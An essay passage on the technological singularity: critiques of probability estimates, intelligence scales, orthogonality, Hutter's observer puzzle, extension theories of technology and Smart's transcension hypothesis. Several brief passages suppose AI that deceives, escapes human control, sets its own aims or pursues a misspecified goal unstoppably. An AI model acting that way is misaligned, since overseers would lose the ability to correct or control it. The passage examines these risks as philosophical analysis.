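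Assigning a probability to the singularity is also not enough by itself to make the concept well defined. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) offer what they call an objective metric and arrive at a probability of 83%. They list nine abilities, such as learning, creativity and the search for purposes. They assign probabilities to each based on seven AI successes, including Deep Blue's chess victory and AlphaGo's win at Go, and update them with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

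The 83% is the average of the nine results. Two of the nine are exactly 50%, the figure Lara and colleagues use where they have no evidence. If they had used 10% instead, the average would be about 75%. Averaging is also a strange choice, because if a general intelligence needs all nine abilities and they are independent, the probabilities should be multiplied, which gives about 14%. Lara and colleagues admit that their method yields no date. It also includes nothing an observer could measure to show that the figure is wrong.

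So the second complaint applies to only some authors. Those who do name a quantity usually choose one that is easy to measure, and must then argue separately that it is connected to the transformation they have in mind.

### Intelligence as a single scale

The philosopher Vincent Müller objects in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, "seem to assume that intelligence is a one-dimensional property". They also seem to assume that intelligent agents are "well-ordered" in the mathematical sense, which means that any two agents can be ranked and every group of them has a lowest member. Müller adds that neither author discusses intelligence at length.

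Ranking systems by intelligence requires a decision about how much each ability matters, which testing cannot supply. Suppose one system scores 9 out of 10 at mathematics and 3 at persuasion, while another scores 4 and 8. If both abilities count equally, the systems tie. If one ability counts for more, the system that is better at it ranks higher.

The lack of a general scale of intelligence only partly weakens the idea of superintelligence. A system that outscores others on every ability ranks higher however anyone weighs those abilities. Good's ultraintelligent machine fits this description, since he required it to surpass people at all intellectual activities. The feedback loop can also start without a general scale, because it requires only the ability to design better AI. Chalmers uses this when he argues from capacities that go along with intelligence, without defining intelligence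 itself.

Müller's criticism counts against claims that machines will be some multiple more intelligent than people. "A billion times more intelligent" means nothing without a scale that has units and a zero, and Kurzweil gets the figure of a billion by counting calculations. The criticism also counts against giving a single date for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. A machine might surpass people at mathematics many years before it surpassed them at running a laboratory, in which case there would be no single day when greater-than-human intelligence appeared.

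A related difficulty is that "intelligence" can change its meaning halfway through an argument. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the standard case that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. It has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

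Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals set by someone else. A general intelligence might decide against a bizarre goal, as people sometimes do. A purely instrumental one might never escape anyone's control; a chess program, for example, has no information about anything outside its board. Häggström (2021), a mathematician who replied to them, agrees that their reconstruction captures an important part of how many researchers think, but warns that "the devil is in the details".

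The chess example is probably the weakest part of Müller and Cannon's argument, because instrumental skill need not be narrow. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a machine with that ability could plan, deceive and design its successors without questioning its goal. But Müller and Cannon are right that an author has to choose one meaning of "intelligence" and keep to it.

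Hutter and Legg also turned their definition into a single number. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its expected performance averaged over all possible environments, with simpler environments given more weight. This meets the demand for one scale, but the scale depends on a choice of weights and does not show that intelligence has only one dimension.

The highest possible score on this scale belongs to an agent that Hutter calls AIXI. No computer could run AIXI, but computers could get closer and closer to it. At face value, this upper limit rules out an intelligence explosion. For example, in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, a perfect player would be as intelligent as anything could be, and running it a million times faster would not make it more intelligent.

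Whether the ceiling matters depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence, I, rises steadily towards a perfect 1. The same intelligence could equally be reported as 1/(1 − I). A program at 0.9 then scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection. This mathematical singularity is an artefact of the measure, since the program plays the same chess on either scale. Ord's distinction in the Forethought paper between growth towards an asymptote and growth that is merely faster than exponential is likewise meaningful only on a fixed scale.

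Hutter finds the original scale more natural in the chess case, but he leaves open whether it is also more natural in the real world. Among very capable competitors, a tiny difference in score might decide who survives, as a split second can decide a race. He also sees no good reason to think that people are near the top.

### Who would see it

Hutter's paper is mainly about the fourth complaint. He imagines a society of software minds living in a virtual world, on computers that keep getting faster. He calls these minds insiders. The outsiders are ordinary people watching from the physical world at their usual speed.

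At first the outsiders can follow events. Once the insiders speed up, the outsiders have to record what happens and play it back in slow motion, so they fall further behind. Eventually their recording equipment cannot keep up either, and they can measure only crude physical properties, such as heat. Even a complete record might not help, because an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that the outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

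Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, which turns a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, from an outward one, which turns more and more matter into computers. An inward explosion would be an interesting physical phenomenon to people at a safe distance, but an outward one would compete with outsiders for resources and probably force them to flee.

If faster computers speed up the insiders' thoughts and surroundings by the same factor, the insiders notice no change in their own world, and a conversation seems to take as long as it ever did. Their only clue is that the outside world seems to slow down. If computing speed followed a hyperbolic curve to its asymptote, the insiders would live through an endless future in a finite stretch of outside time, and the outside world would appear to stop.

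If the new computing power is used to run more inhabitants rather than faster ones, no individual becomes more intelligent. The society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people involved in a decision and its quality.

The outsiders see a speed explosion that becomes unintelligible, and the insiders see ordinary life. Since neither group sees an intelligence explosion, Hutter asks in what sense one has happened at all.

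Behind this puzzle is the difference between thinking faster and being more intelligent, which Vinge had already noticed in his example of the speeded-up dog. Hutter takes it further by asking what has been speeded up:

- If the agent and its surroundings both speed up, nothing changes except by an outside clock.
- If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it sees, so its decisions are better reasoned. But it receives less new information for every hour of its own thinking.
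- If only the surroundings speed up, the agent has more information for each decision and less time to consider it.

A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a person would have almost three years to think during one day. But it would also have to wait almost three years, by its own clock, for the result of a laboratory experiment that took a day. Speed therefore helps a great deal with a chess problem, but less with a disease that researchers don't have enough data about.

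The fourth complaint, that the concept depends on the observer, does not make it incoherent. The time of sunrise also depends on the observer's location, so almanacs state the location. Outsiders could measure a speed explosion by using clocks and counting computers. Hutter's claim that they could not recognise the intelligence is more worrying.

That conclusion seems to depend on the insiders keeping to themselves. People can judge some work they could not have done. A proof that is very hard to find may be fairly easy to check, and a patient can tell whether a drug has worked without understanding its chemistry. If the insiders sent out proofs and medicines, outsiders would have evidence of growing ability for as long as they could check the results. Hutter allows for insiders who pass on information at a speed people can digest, but he expects this to be brief.

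An exponential curve has no fixed point where growth takes off. The writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium, an online book, that the takeoff will therefore always seem to be "just about now", so the singularity will seem near to observers at any time.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agrees with Kelly about the shape of the curve but replies that its effects change. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, the same eightfold rise, and the consequences were far greater. This is a good answer to Kelly, but it also makes the singularity a fact about effects on people, so anyone defining it has to say which effects count.

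### The defence from common features

Eden accepts that the accounts vary, and in *The Technological Singularity* (2016) he reports doubts that the term is even meaningful. His defence is that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features:

- Acceleration: some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows at an increasing pace.
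- Discontinuity: human history reaches a turning point, whether it lasts hours or decades.
- Superintelligence: minds appear that are so capable that existing measures such as IQ tell people nothing useful about them.

An earlier definition, from an overview by Eden, Steinhart and two colleagues (2012) in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describes the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change civilisation. They left out superintelligence because they took it to be implied.

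Kurzweil, the most famous advocate of the singularity, is hard to fit under this definition. He plainly accepts acceleration and superintelligence, but he denies that the curve has any break, so he rejects discontinuity if the term means a break of that kind. In his reply to Kelly, he adds that the singularity "is not a discrete event".

Eden can reply that by discontinuity he means a break in human affairs. Kurzweil does believe in such a break, and so meets this definition, since he attributes the difficulty of seeing past the event horizon to the "profound transformation" the singularity represents. However, discontinuity then becomes a judgement about how important a change is, which nobody can determine from a graph.

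According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees superintelligent machines as one more step in a long cosmic development, no more important than earlier ones. Kurzweil and Chaisson could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a singularity had occurred.

Other accounts lack a different feature. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant speed, without accelerating, and one day passes the human level. People would be surprised, because they notice differences in intelligence much more near their own level. Hutter's speed explosion has acceleration but perhaps no superintelligence. Eden could say that these are not careful accounts of a singularity, but then the word "careful", rather than his definition, would determine what counts as one. His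 three features describe well what most advocates have in mind, but they are less useful for deciding whether a particular forecast has come true.

### Doing without the word

Another response is to drop the word "singularity" and argue about the mechanism. Muehlhauser and Salamon do this because people associate the word with claims the two don't wish to defend. They begin by stating that they do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that hardware determines progress in software, that faster computers think faster, or that technological trends are exponential. Their remaining argument is that machines could improve machines. According to AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, no longer use "singularity" much.

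Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a recent example of the same approach, separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop will probably be automated first and has the shortest delays, since it only requires training new models. Chip production will probably come last and has the longest delays, because it requires building factories. An explosion might need only the software loop, or the first two, or all three. Researchers can investigate each loop separately, for instance by asking how much of the work AI already does and how long one round takes.

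This escapes the first complaint almost completely and makes the second much easier to answer. It doesn't escape the third, since "intelligence explosion" still contains the word "intelligence", and it gives up some of what made the singularity interesting. A fast feedback loop in chip design would not by itself show that people had lost the ability to understand their world. Anyone who wants to make that larger claim, under whatever name, needs to state:

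- the quantity that is supposed to change, how to measure it, and why it matters to the transformation in question;
- the threshold at which the singularity counts as having arrived, with a reason for choosing that level;
- a range of dates, including a last date after which the author would admit to having been wrong, as Vinge did when he wrote that he would be surprised by an arrival after 2030;
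- the observer whose clock and understanding count, who might be an unaided person, a person working with AI, or one of the machines.

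## Technology as extension, and whether AI that designs AI still fits

The idea that the singularity is the last stage of technology depends on a view of what technology has been so far. According to the extension theory of technology, artefacts extend human organs, senses, faculties or intentions. A hammer adds force to the arm, and a telescope adds range to the eye. If AI systems chose their own aims and designed their own successors, it would be hard to say whose abilities they extended. Philosophers disagree about what artefacts extend, and therefore about when extension would end.

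### Five versions of the theory

In 1877, the German philosopher Ernst Kapp published the first detailed account of technology as an extension of the body. He held that people unconsciously transfer the form and function of their organs to the things they make. The bent finger becomes a hook, the hollow of the hand becomes a bowl, and the nerves become telegraph cables. To count as an extension in Kapp's sense, an artefact must do the work of an organ and resemble it in shape because its makers, knowingly or not, took the organ as their model.

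Many artefacts have no such model. In *Theories of Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2000) gives fishing nets, books, lighters, telephones and aeroplanes as examples. Anything resembles anything else in some respect, so a likeness between a fishing net and webbed fingers would not show that the net was modelled on them.

In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan held that every technology takes over or supplements something the body or mind already does, and does it with more power or speed. Clothing extends the skin's control of heat, the wheel extends the feet, and radio extends hearing over long distances. An artefact is an extension in McLuhan's sense if some human faculty performs the same function less powerfully or more slowly. He made no claim about the artefact's shape. He also believed that each extension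 numbs the faculty it extends.

Brey points out that electric light is a counterexample, because no human organ gives off even a modest amount of light. Explosives and electromagnets have no human counterpart either. A defender of McLuhan could say that an ioniser and a hand both "transform matter", but the theory has almost no content at that level of abstraction.

The American philosopher David Rothenberg argues in *Hand's End* (1993) that technology mainly extends human intentions. A farmer who wants water on a dry field digs an irrigation ditch, and the ditch keeps bringing water after the farmer has gone home. So an artefact counts as an extension if it puts somebody's intention into effect. Rothenberg adds that technology can extend only the faculties that people understand mechanically, which leaves out judgement, morality and what he calls the sense of place.

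Brey finds it hard to see how technology could extend an intention. A ditch gives the farmer another means of watering a field, but it doesn't enlarge the wish to water it. Brey's own theory is therefore that technology extends people's means of realising their intentions. People start out with only their bodies and minds, and artefacts add to these means. Someone who wants an apple ten feet up an unclimbable tree can't get it unaided, but can with a ladder. An artefact counts as an extension if it adds to somebody's means in this way, whether or not it resembles the body. Brey calls a lighter a complementary extension, because it provides an ability that nobody has by nature, and a telescope an amplificatory one, because it improves an ability people already have.

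Brey's thesis is close to being true by definition, which is why he can claim that it has no counterexamples. Anything outside the body that helps people get what they want adds to their means. Brey accepts that this includes animals and other people. In his example, a landlord who can't work out how much rice to plant hires an expert to calculate it, and the expert becomes an extension of the landlord's mind. A theory that covers hired experts as well as tools explains little about technology in particular. Brey suggests that technical artefacts differ because somebody designed them to be extensions.

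Clive Lawson proposed a narrower theory in 2010, in which technical activity means harnessing the causal powers of material artefacts to extend what people can do, and the added capability lasts only as long as the activity. A person with a drill can make a hole in steel, but loses that ability when they put the drill down. Unlike Brey, Lawson excludes money, because a banknote works through people's agreement to accept it and not through anything the paper does.

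Lawson's account is hard to apply to thinking, because it is unclear how much an artefact must contribute to a mental capability to extend it. A radiator that keeps a mathematician warm enough to work contributes causally to her proof, but few people would call it an extension of her reasoning.

### Five artefacts

Here is how each theory classifies five artefacts, from a hand tool to the kind of AI system that writers on the singularity have in mind:

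| | Kapp | McLuhan | Rothenberg | Brey | Lawson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculator | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| AI that does research to human-set priorities | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, while people direct it |
| AI that sets its own aims and designs its successor | No | Mostly | No | Only while people can use it | No |

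The hammer passes every test. A fist can already pound things, and a hammer looks a little like a fist on a forearm.

Kapp's theory cannot account for the calculator, because although people do arithmetic with their minds, no organ has keys and a display. The other four theories account for it easily. Brey describes the user and the calculator as a single unit, in which the user knows what operations to perform and in what order, and the calculator carries them out.

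The thermostat works without anyone's involvement once its owner has set it to 20 degrees and gone to sleep. The philosopher Don Ihde calls this a "background relation", which Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, explains as technology that operates without becoming visible to people as an object. McLuhan's theory covers the thermostat because the body also regulates heat, and he called houses collective skins. Rothenberg and Brey can point out that the owner chose the temperature. Lawson's theory has more trouble covering it, because the sleeping owner isn't doing anything that harnesses the thermostat's powers. Lawson could count sleeping in a warm house as a technical activity, but then "activity" would mean very little.

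Suppose a company asks an AI system for a better battery, and the system reads the literature, chooses experiments and analyses the results. Engineers took the idea of artificial neural networks from nerve cells, which might fit Kapp's account, but a rack of computer chips does not have the form of a brain. McLuhan would see the system as faster thinking. For Brey, it is in the same position as the landlord's expert. Lawson can accept it as an extension as long as people direct the work and use what it produces.

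The system passes the main test in Rothenberg's theory because it carries out the company's intention to have a better battery. But deciding which experiments are worth running looks like judgement, which Rothenberg thought technology could not extend. He would have to say either that the system isn't exercising judgement or that he was wrong about this limit.

The last system chooses its own aims and designs its successor. Kapp's theory now fails for a new reason, whatever the successor looks like, because projection requires a human maker and this maker has no human body. Rothenberg's theory fails because the successor carries out no person's intention. The first machine may still embody its makers' intention to build something with its own aims, but little of that intention would remain after a few generations. Lawson's theory doesn't fit either, because nobody is harnessing anything.

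McLuhan's test depends on a technology's function, not its purpose, and this leads to an odd result. A machine that reasons faster than people extends a human function even if it ignores or harms them, so a runaway AI would largely count as an extension of the human mind. Only its abilities with no human counterpart would fall outside the theory. An ordinary light bulb would not count as an extension at all, because people do not give off light.

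Brey's test does not exclude an AI that has its own aims. The landlord's expert has aims too, such as earning a living, and he still extends the landlord's abilities while he does the calculation. Such an AI would likewise extend people's abilities, but only for as long as they could get it to do things they wanted.

Kapp and McLuhan compare artefacts with the human body and mind, and their theories fail at points unrelated to whether people control the machine. Rothenberg, Brey and Lawson tie extension to what people are trying to do, so only their theories give a clear reason to say that extension would end with a self-directing AI.

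### The argument that extension ends

With a purpose-based theory like Brey's, the argument that technology past the singularity is no longer extension goes roughly like this:

1. An artefact extends people only if it adds to what they can do for some purpose of their own.
2. Technology so far has met this condition, because people set its tasks or used its results.
3. After the singularity, machines will design machines in pursuit of aims that machines have chosen, and no human faculty or purpose will remain in the loop.
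4. Those machines will add nothing to what people can do for their own purposes.
5. Technology after the singularity will therefore no longer be an extension of people.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that no human faculty or purpose remains involved when AI designs AI. A technology can still be an extension when no human faculty is involved, as when a thermostat heats a house at night. It stops being one only if no human purpose is involved either.

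Good's feedback loop supports only the claim about faculties. Machines that become better designers than people won't necessarily choose what to design for. If Good's ultraintelligent machine were "docile enough" to stay under control, it would be the most powerful extension anyone had ever had by Brey's test, even if no engineer understood its designs. An airline passenger can't follow what the autopilot is doing either, but still gets to the right city. A singularity in which technology merely changed faster than people could follow would therefore not end extension, although people who could not judge a machine's results might find it hard to tell whether it was still serving them.

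Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, gives a reason to think that people would also stop setting the technology's purposes. He distinguishes a tool, which reflects the priorities of its programmers, from a tool-user, which has priorities of its own. Organisms are tool-users because they maintain and reproduce themselves. People want artificial general intelligence to exceed human abilities and to work without supervision, and Bruiger doubts that a tool could do this. If he is right, engineers who keep making AI more capable will eventually have to give up control over its aims.

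The argument does not connect better design to a loss of human purpose. Bruiger's doubt would supply that connection, but he does not prove it, and he allows that there may be a narrow margin in which a system is a superior tool without being quite autonomous. Whether that margin exists depends on how controllable real AI systems turn out to be, which no theory of technology can settle in advance.

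Some philosophers think technology is already ceasing to be an extension of its users. In *More than a tool*, Vacura (2025) divides the history of technology into stages, from sticks and hammers through levers and powered machines to neural networks. He argues that a crane still extends the operator's limbs, because an experienced operator attends to the load and forgets about the levers. But he thinks neural networks go beyond tools as people have understood them, because they are partly autonomous, their workings are opaque and their outputs are unpredictable.

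Vacura is right that people don't feel a neural network to be part of their body, as they may with a crane or a blind man's cane. But this shows only that the network isn't an extension of the body. It can still be a means to an end, just as a horse is a means of transport even though it is also partly autonomous, opaque and sometimes unpredictable.

### Replies that keep people in the loop

Kurzweil's merger keeps people involved by making the machine part of them. Brey distinguishes external means, which a person can lose, from inalienable ones, such as arms and memory. A brain implant that did some of its owner's thinking would be moving from the first group to the second, and its aims would be its owner's. For people who merge, this answers the argument, provided that they still decide what the combined mind wants. It doesn't help if the machine part does nearly all the thinking and the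 biological part just goes along.

Jörg Noller describes AI as an extension of human agency, in which people supply the purposes and AI helps to realise them. He rejects both the merger and the view that AI is just a tool. People provide the data, as when a chatbot learns from text on the internet, and they design the algorithms to solve problems they have. AI always needs an aim from outside, which it gets from "autonomous human beings".

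This is a good description of an AI system that does research according to priorities set by humans. But Noller's evidence concerns present-day neural networks, so it doesn't support his "always". He doesn't show that a machine could never come to choose its own aims. The human origin of the data doesn't rule that out either, since children learn language from their parents and then use it to pursue aims their parents never had.

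Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, thinks it is a mistake to set people against machines. In his manifesto against the singularity, *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, he proposes "extended intelligence" as a better term than artificial intelligence, and attributes this intelligence to a whole system of people and machines. In a passage reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Extended Intelligence*, he asks whether intelligence hasn't always resided beyond any single mind. If it has, then AI adds to a network that was never located in one person's head, and there is no point at which it becomes separate from that network.

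Ito's own account of corporations counts against this. He compares their behaviour to cancer, because they pursue growth with little regard for the society around them. Corporations are made up of people, yet on his view they may work against human interests, and a network of people and AI systems could do the same. Ito also grants that machines with emergent intelligence have "discernibly different goals and methodologies", so belonging to the same system as people would not guarantee that the machines served human purposes.

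Braga and Logan (2017), who work in McLuhan's tradition, deny that a machine could have aims at all. In *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, they argue that computers will never be smarter than the people who make them, and that AI cannot act because it has no goals, feelings or emotions. Logan (2018) adds in *The Medium is the Mess-iah* that wisdom requires values, which computers cannot have. If this is true, no AI will ever set its own aims, and even a very capable one will remain somebody's instrument.

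A machine's lack of feelings is a weak reason to conclude that it can't act. A chess program doesn't care about winning, but it will sacrifice its queen if that leads to checkmate. Braga and Logan could fairly answer that winning is the programmer's goal. But a programmer can specify a goal badly, and a powerful machine might then pursue something nobody wanted, with nobody able to stop it. It would no longer serve human purposes, though it had no values of its own. So technology could stop being an extension of people by mistake, even if Braga and Logan are right about what machines lack.

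Another reply is that tools helped shape human beings from the start. The National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* draws on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who argues that stone tools and symbols helped bring about the change from australopithecines to early humans, including the growth of the brain. It also quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's remark that "we have always been cyborgs". If Deacon is right, tools partly produced the bodies and minds that Brey treats as people's original means, and there was never a sharp line between human beings and their extensions.

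One reader commented under the essay that it was something of a bait-and-switch, since it opens with machines that may surpass people and then turns to what people have always been. The complaint seems right. People and tools can shape each other only if people take part. McLuhan made this point in a passage that Braga and Logan quote, where he called man "the sex organs of the machine world", meaning that people help machines to evolve as bees help plants to reproduce. Machines that designed and built their own successors would no longer need people for this.

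### Older things that escaped

AI would not be the first thing to run without human attention, so extension may already have ended in some cases. Light bulbs and thermostats are not evidence of this, because both do what their owners want. McLuhan's and Lawson's theories failed to account for these devices only because the theories were too narrow.

Animals are a better precedent for AI that designs AI, because they have aims of their own and reproduce without human design. Brey counts trained animals as extensions of their owners, and notes that before the large-scale use of water mills in the eleventh century, animals and other people were the only reliable means of getting work done. A horse extends its rider's abilities only while it goes where the rider wants. If it escapes and joins a wild herd, it is no longer an extension of the rider, and neither are any foals it has there.

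By Brey's test, things have been ceasing to be extensions for thousands of years, and a self-directing AI would be another case. This makes the singularity less of a break than the argument suggests, but AI could be much harder to recover than a runaway horse. People can usually catch the horse, and its foals are no better than it was at avoiding capture. If each AI system designed a more capable successor, people might never be able to bring the later ones back into use.

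Technology has often extended some people's abilities at the expense of others. This is another complication for the argument that extension ends, which treats humanity as a single user. Brey describes what the historian Lewis Mumford called a megamachine, a system in which an absolute monarch commands a vast number of people as if they were machine parts, for instance to build pyramids. The megamachine extended the monarch's abilities, but hardly those of the labourers who dragged the stones. Similarly, an AI system that obeyed only the company that built it would still extend its owners' abilities, even if nobody else could understand or control it.

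## Implosion and the idea of a final stage of technology

Technology could keep developing after it stopped extending anyone, so the end of extension would not make the singularity a final stage. Some writers expect a final stage because they think technology is taking ever smaller and denser forms and must eventually run out of room. "Implosion" is a natural word for this, although Good and most later writers call the rise of machine intelligence an explosion.

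Computing has undergone both an explosion, in Good's sense of a rapid rise in the amount of something, and an implosion, which is a movement inward. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimates in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) that an iPhone 4, which weighs about 130 grams, was roughly 100 times faster than an $8 million Cray supercomputer of a few decades earlier. The amount of computing rose rapidly as the computer shrank from a row of cabinets to pocket size.

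### Implosion in media theory

McLuhan gave "implosion" its meaning in media theory. Gary Genosko, in *Implosion Today*, explains that McLuhan contrasted it with the explosion of the age of print and machinery, which spread outward from centres to margins. Electric media reverse the direction by removing distance and delay. A government that sent its orders by ship had to leave a distant colony to itself for weeks, but with a telephone it can reach the colony at once. McLuhan concluded that no place is marginal any longer, and called the result a global village. Genosko points out that this view can leave out colonial power and the question of who owns the networks.

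The French theorist Paul Virilio expected war rather than a global village. He thought instant communication would leave people no time to reflect, and that automated decisions would settle the last war almost at once. This is close to the idea of change too fast for people to follow, but it would require only fast, simple machines rather than superhuman intelligence.

The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard argued that meaning implodes. The differences between sender and receiver, and between media and reality, collapse until people are merely fascinated by the medium. Watching hours of rolling news about a disaster without learning anything new may be a mild example. Baudrillard thought this implosion was inevitable, though it might happen slowly. Genosko compares the implosion to a black hole, but he is writing about audiences, and his own example of a slow implosion is climate change.

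None of this is a theory of machines that design better machines. Vinge used the black hole only as an image of a future that people cannot see into, so his isn't an implosion theory either, even though a black hole can form when a star collapses inward. Hutter's "inward explosion", in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, comes closer. John Smart has the fullest theory of this kind, and he usually calls the process "compression".

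### Smart's argument for turning inward

Smart sets out the argument in *Evo Devo Universe?*, a chapter in a NASA book on cosmic evolution and culture. He begins with a trend that he calls STEM compression, after the initials of space, time, energy and matter. He thinks the most complex systems in the universe use all four ever more densely and efficiently:

- **Space.** Complexity has concentrated in smaller and smaller places, from matter spread across the early universe to galaxies, stars, living planets and cities, with intelligent technology next.
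- **Time.** New kinds of complexity have appeared at shorter and shorter intervals.
- **Energy.** More energy flows through each gram of the newer systems every second. Chaisson calls this quantity energy rate density. By this measure a houseplant outranks the Sun, whose enormous output comes from an even more enormous mass.
- **Matter.** Cells pack DNA tightly, and engineers fit ever more transistors onto a chip.

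Extending this trend, Smart expects computers that repair and improve themselves to learn about ten million times as fast as human society, so they could repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in about fifty years. He expects each kind of computer to reach its limits eventually and be replaced by a denser kind. After machines built from molecules, he expects machines that compute with the insides of atoms.

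The series must end because matter can get only so dense before it becomes a black hole. Smart borrows the physicist Seth Lloyd's idea that a black hole would be the ultimate computer. An ordinary processor spends time waiting for data to arrive from memory. At the density of a black hole, a signal can cross the whole system in about the time it takes to change a single bit, so there is almost no waiting. Time also runs more slowly near a black hole than in the rest of the universe. A civilisation there would see the outside universe age quickly, and by its own clock it could soon learn whatever was left to learn.

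Smart calls this destination the "developmental singularity" and suggests that computing could level off there within hundreds of years. *The Transcension Hypothesis*, Owen Nicholas's 2012 summary of Smart's work, gives a figure of 600 years if Moore's law holds.

Smart's last step concerns the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilisations turn inward and leave the visible universe. The general idea predates the computer. Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), classes it as a variation on the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's proposal that advanced civilisations turn into something nobody would recognise as a civilisation.

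### Testing the answer to the Fermi paradox

Smart deserves credit for proposing tests of his idea. He predicts that the radio and television signals a civilisation leaks into space will always stop as it reaches its own technological singularity. He also predicts that planets with signs of life will be rarer towards the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where older civilisations have had time to leave.

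The radio test is far beyond present telescopes. Nicholas says a civilisation leaks radio signals for about 200 years, and expected the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope, to cover about 1,000 Sun-like stars. Even if every one of those stars had produced a civilisation at some random time in the past billion years, the chance of detecting any of them during its 200 years of leaking signals would be about one in 5,000.

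Even a successful observation would be hard to interpret. Earth is already becoming quieter for a reason unrelated to black holes, because people have moved so much communication to fibre-optic cables. Counting planets with life is a better test, since it doesn't depend on observing a civilisation at the right moment. But astronomers would still have to rule out ordinary reasons for a shortage near the centre of the galaxy, such as more frequent exploding stars.

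Some versions of the idea are harder to test than Smart's. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes an "unconstrained transcension" that leaves advanced civilisations undetectable. A failure to detect any is consistent with that proposal, but equally consistent with there being none.

### Objections to the inward turn

Smart's energy figures do not support the leap he needs. He writes that computers have an energy rate density about ten million times that of human culture. But the table he reproduces from Chaisson's earlier work implies a factor of about 200,000, and it compares a bare chip with a whole society. In 2014 Chaisson published figures for whole machines. Here are some values from both, in ergs per second per gram:

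| System | Energy rate density |
|---|---|
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Laptop | 280,000 |
| Modern society | 500,000 |
| Titan supercomputer | about 500,000 |
| Military jet | about 100 million |
| Pentium II chip, without the rest of the computer | about 100 billion |

Measured as whole machines, computers score about the same as brains and societies, and jets score far higher than all three. Chaisson treats the quantity as a measure of complexity and warns that it doesn't necessarily measure intelligence. The trend up to human society may be real, but it gives little reason to think computers are about to surpass people by a factor of ten million.

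Theodore Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, also doubts the trend in time. He argues that the complexity of the universe is now at its maximum. By his count, the runaway trend should have produced five new milestones in the past twenty years or so, and he finds none. His count depends on what he judges to be a milestone, and the counts that show acceleration depend on similar judgements.

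Civilisations might expand outward even if their computing turns inward. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that a civilisation could do most of its thinking in dense local computers and still send cheap probes and archives to nearby stars. The history of technology on Earth supports this. Transistors shrank, but manufacturers made so many that Chaisson thinks they may outnumber the clay bricks people have ever made. He also notes that drivers often use fuel-efficient cars more because they cost less to run. Efficiency lets people do more with the same resources, but they have usually used more resources as well.

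Smart replies that probes would not be worth sending. They might also make other civilisations more like the sender, leaving them all less to learn from one another when they finally met. He thinks advanced civilisations might therefore adopt an ethical rule against sending them.

But a solution to the Fermi paradox has to apply to every civilisation. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that a single civilisation that sent out self-copying probes could have reached every star by now. Smart says that civilisations which stayed in ordinary space would be "developmental failures" and very rare. But if the galaxy had produced a million civilisations and only one in ten thousand failed to turn inward, there would still be a hundred to fill it with probes.

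Smart believes failures would be so rare because he compares the universe to a growing organism. Identical twins differ in many details, but both go through childhood, puberty and old age. He thinks civilisations likewise differ in their histories but go through the same main stages.

When Smart restated the theory on the Centauri Dreams website in 2021, a reader suggested that he was mistaking survivorship for development, since embryos with serious defects die early and the survivors look reliable. Smart replied that selection explains only part of this reliability, because a mature body also has regulatory systems that an embryo lacks. This is a reasonable account of bodies, and biologists know how embryos develop because they have observed enormous numbers of them and because natural selection explains why development is so reliable. But nobody has observed a second technological civilisation.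 To explain why a universe would develop, Smart proposes that universes reproduce, perhaps through black holes, and undergo natural selection themselves. He admits that this part of his theory is a "just so" story until someone can test it.

### What kind of end point

"End point" can mean at least three different things when people apply it to the singularity:

- A limit of foresight, beyond which people cannot predict what will happen.
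- A last stage, after which technology develops no further.
- A goal, towards which history was heading all along.

None of these implies the others. Technology can keep developing past the point where anyone can predict it, and it can stop developing without anyone having planned it. Vinge's black hole describes a limit on foresight, and he expected a great deal to happen beyond it.

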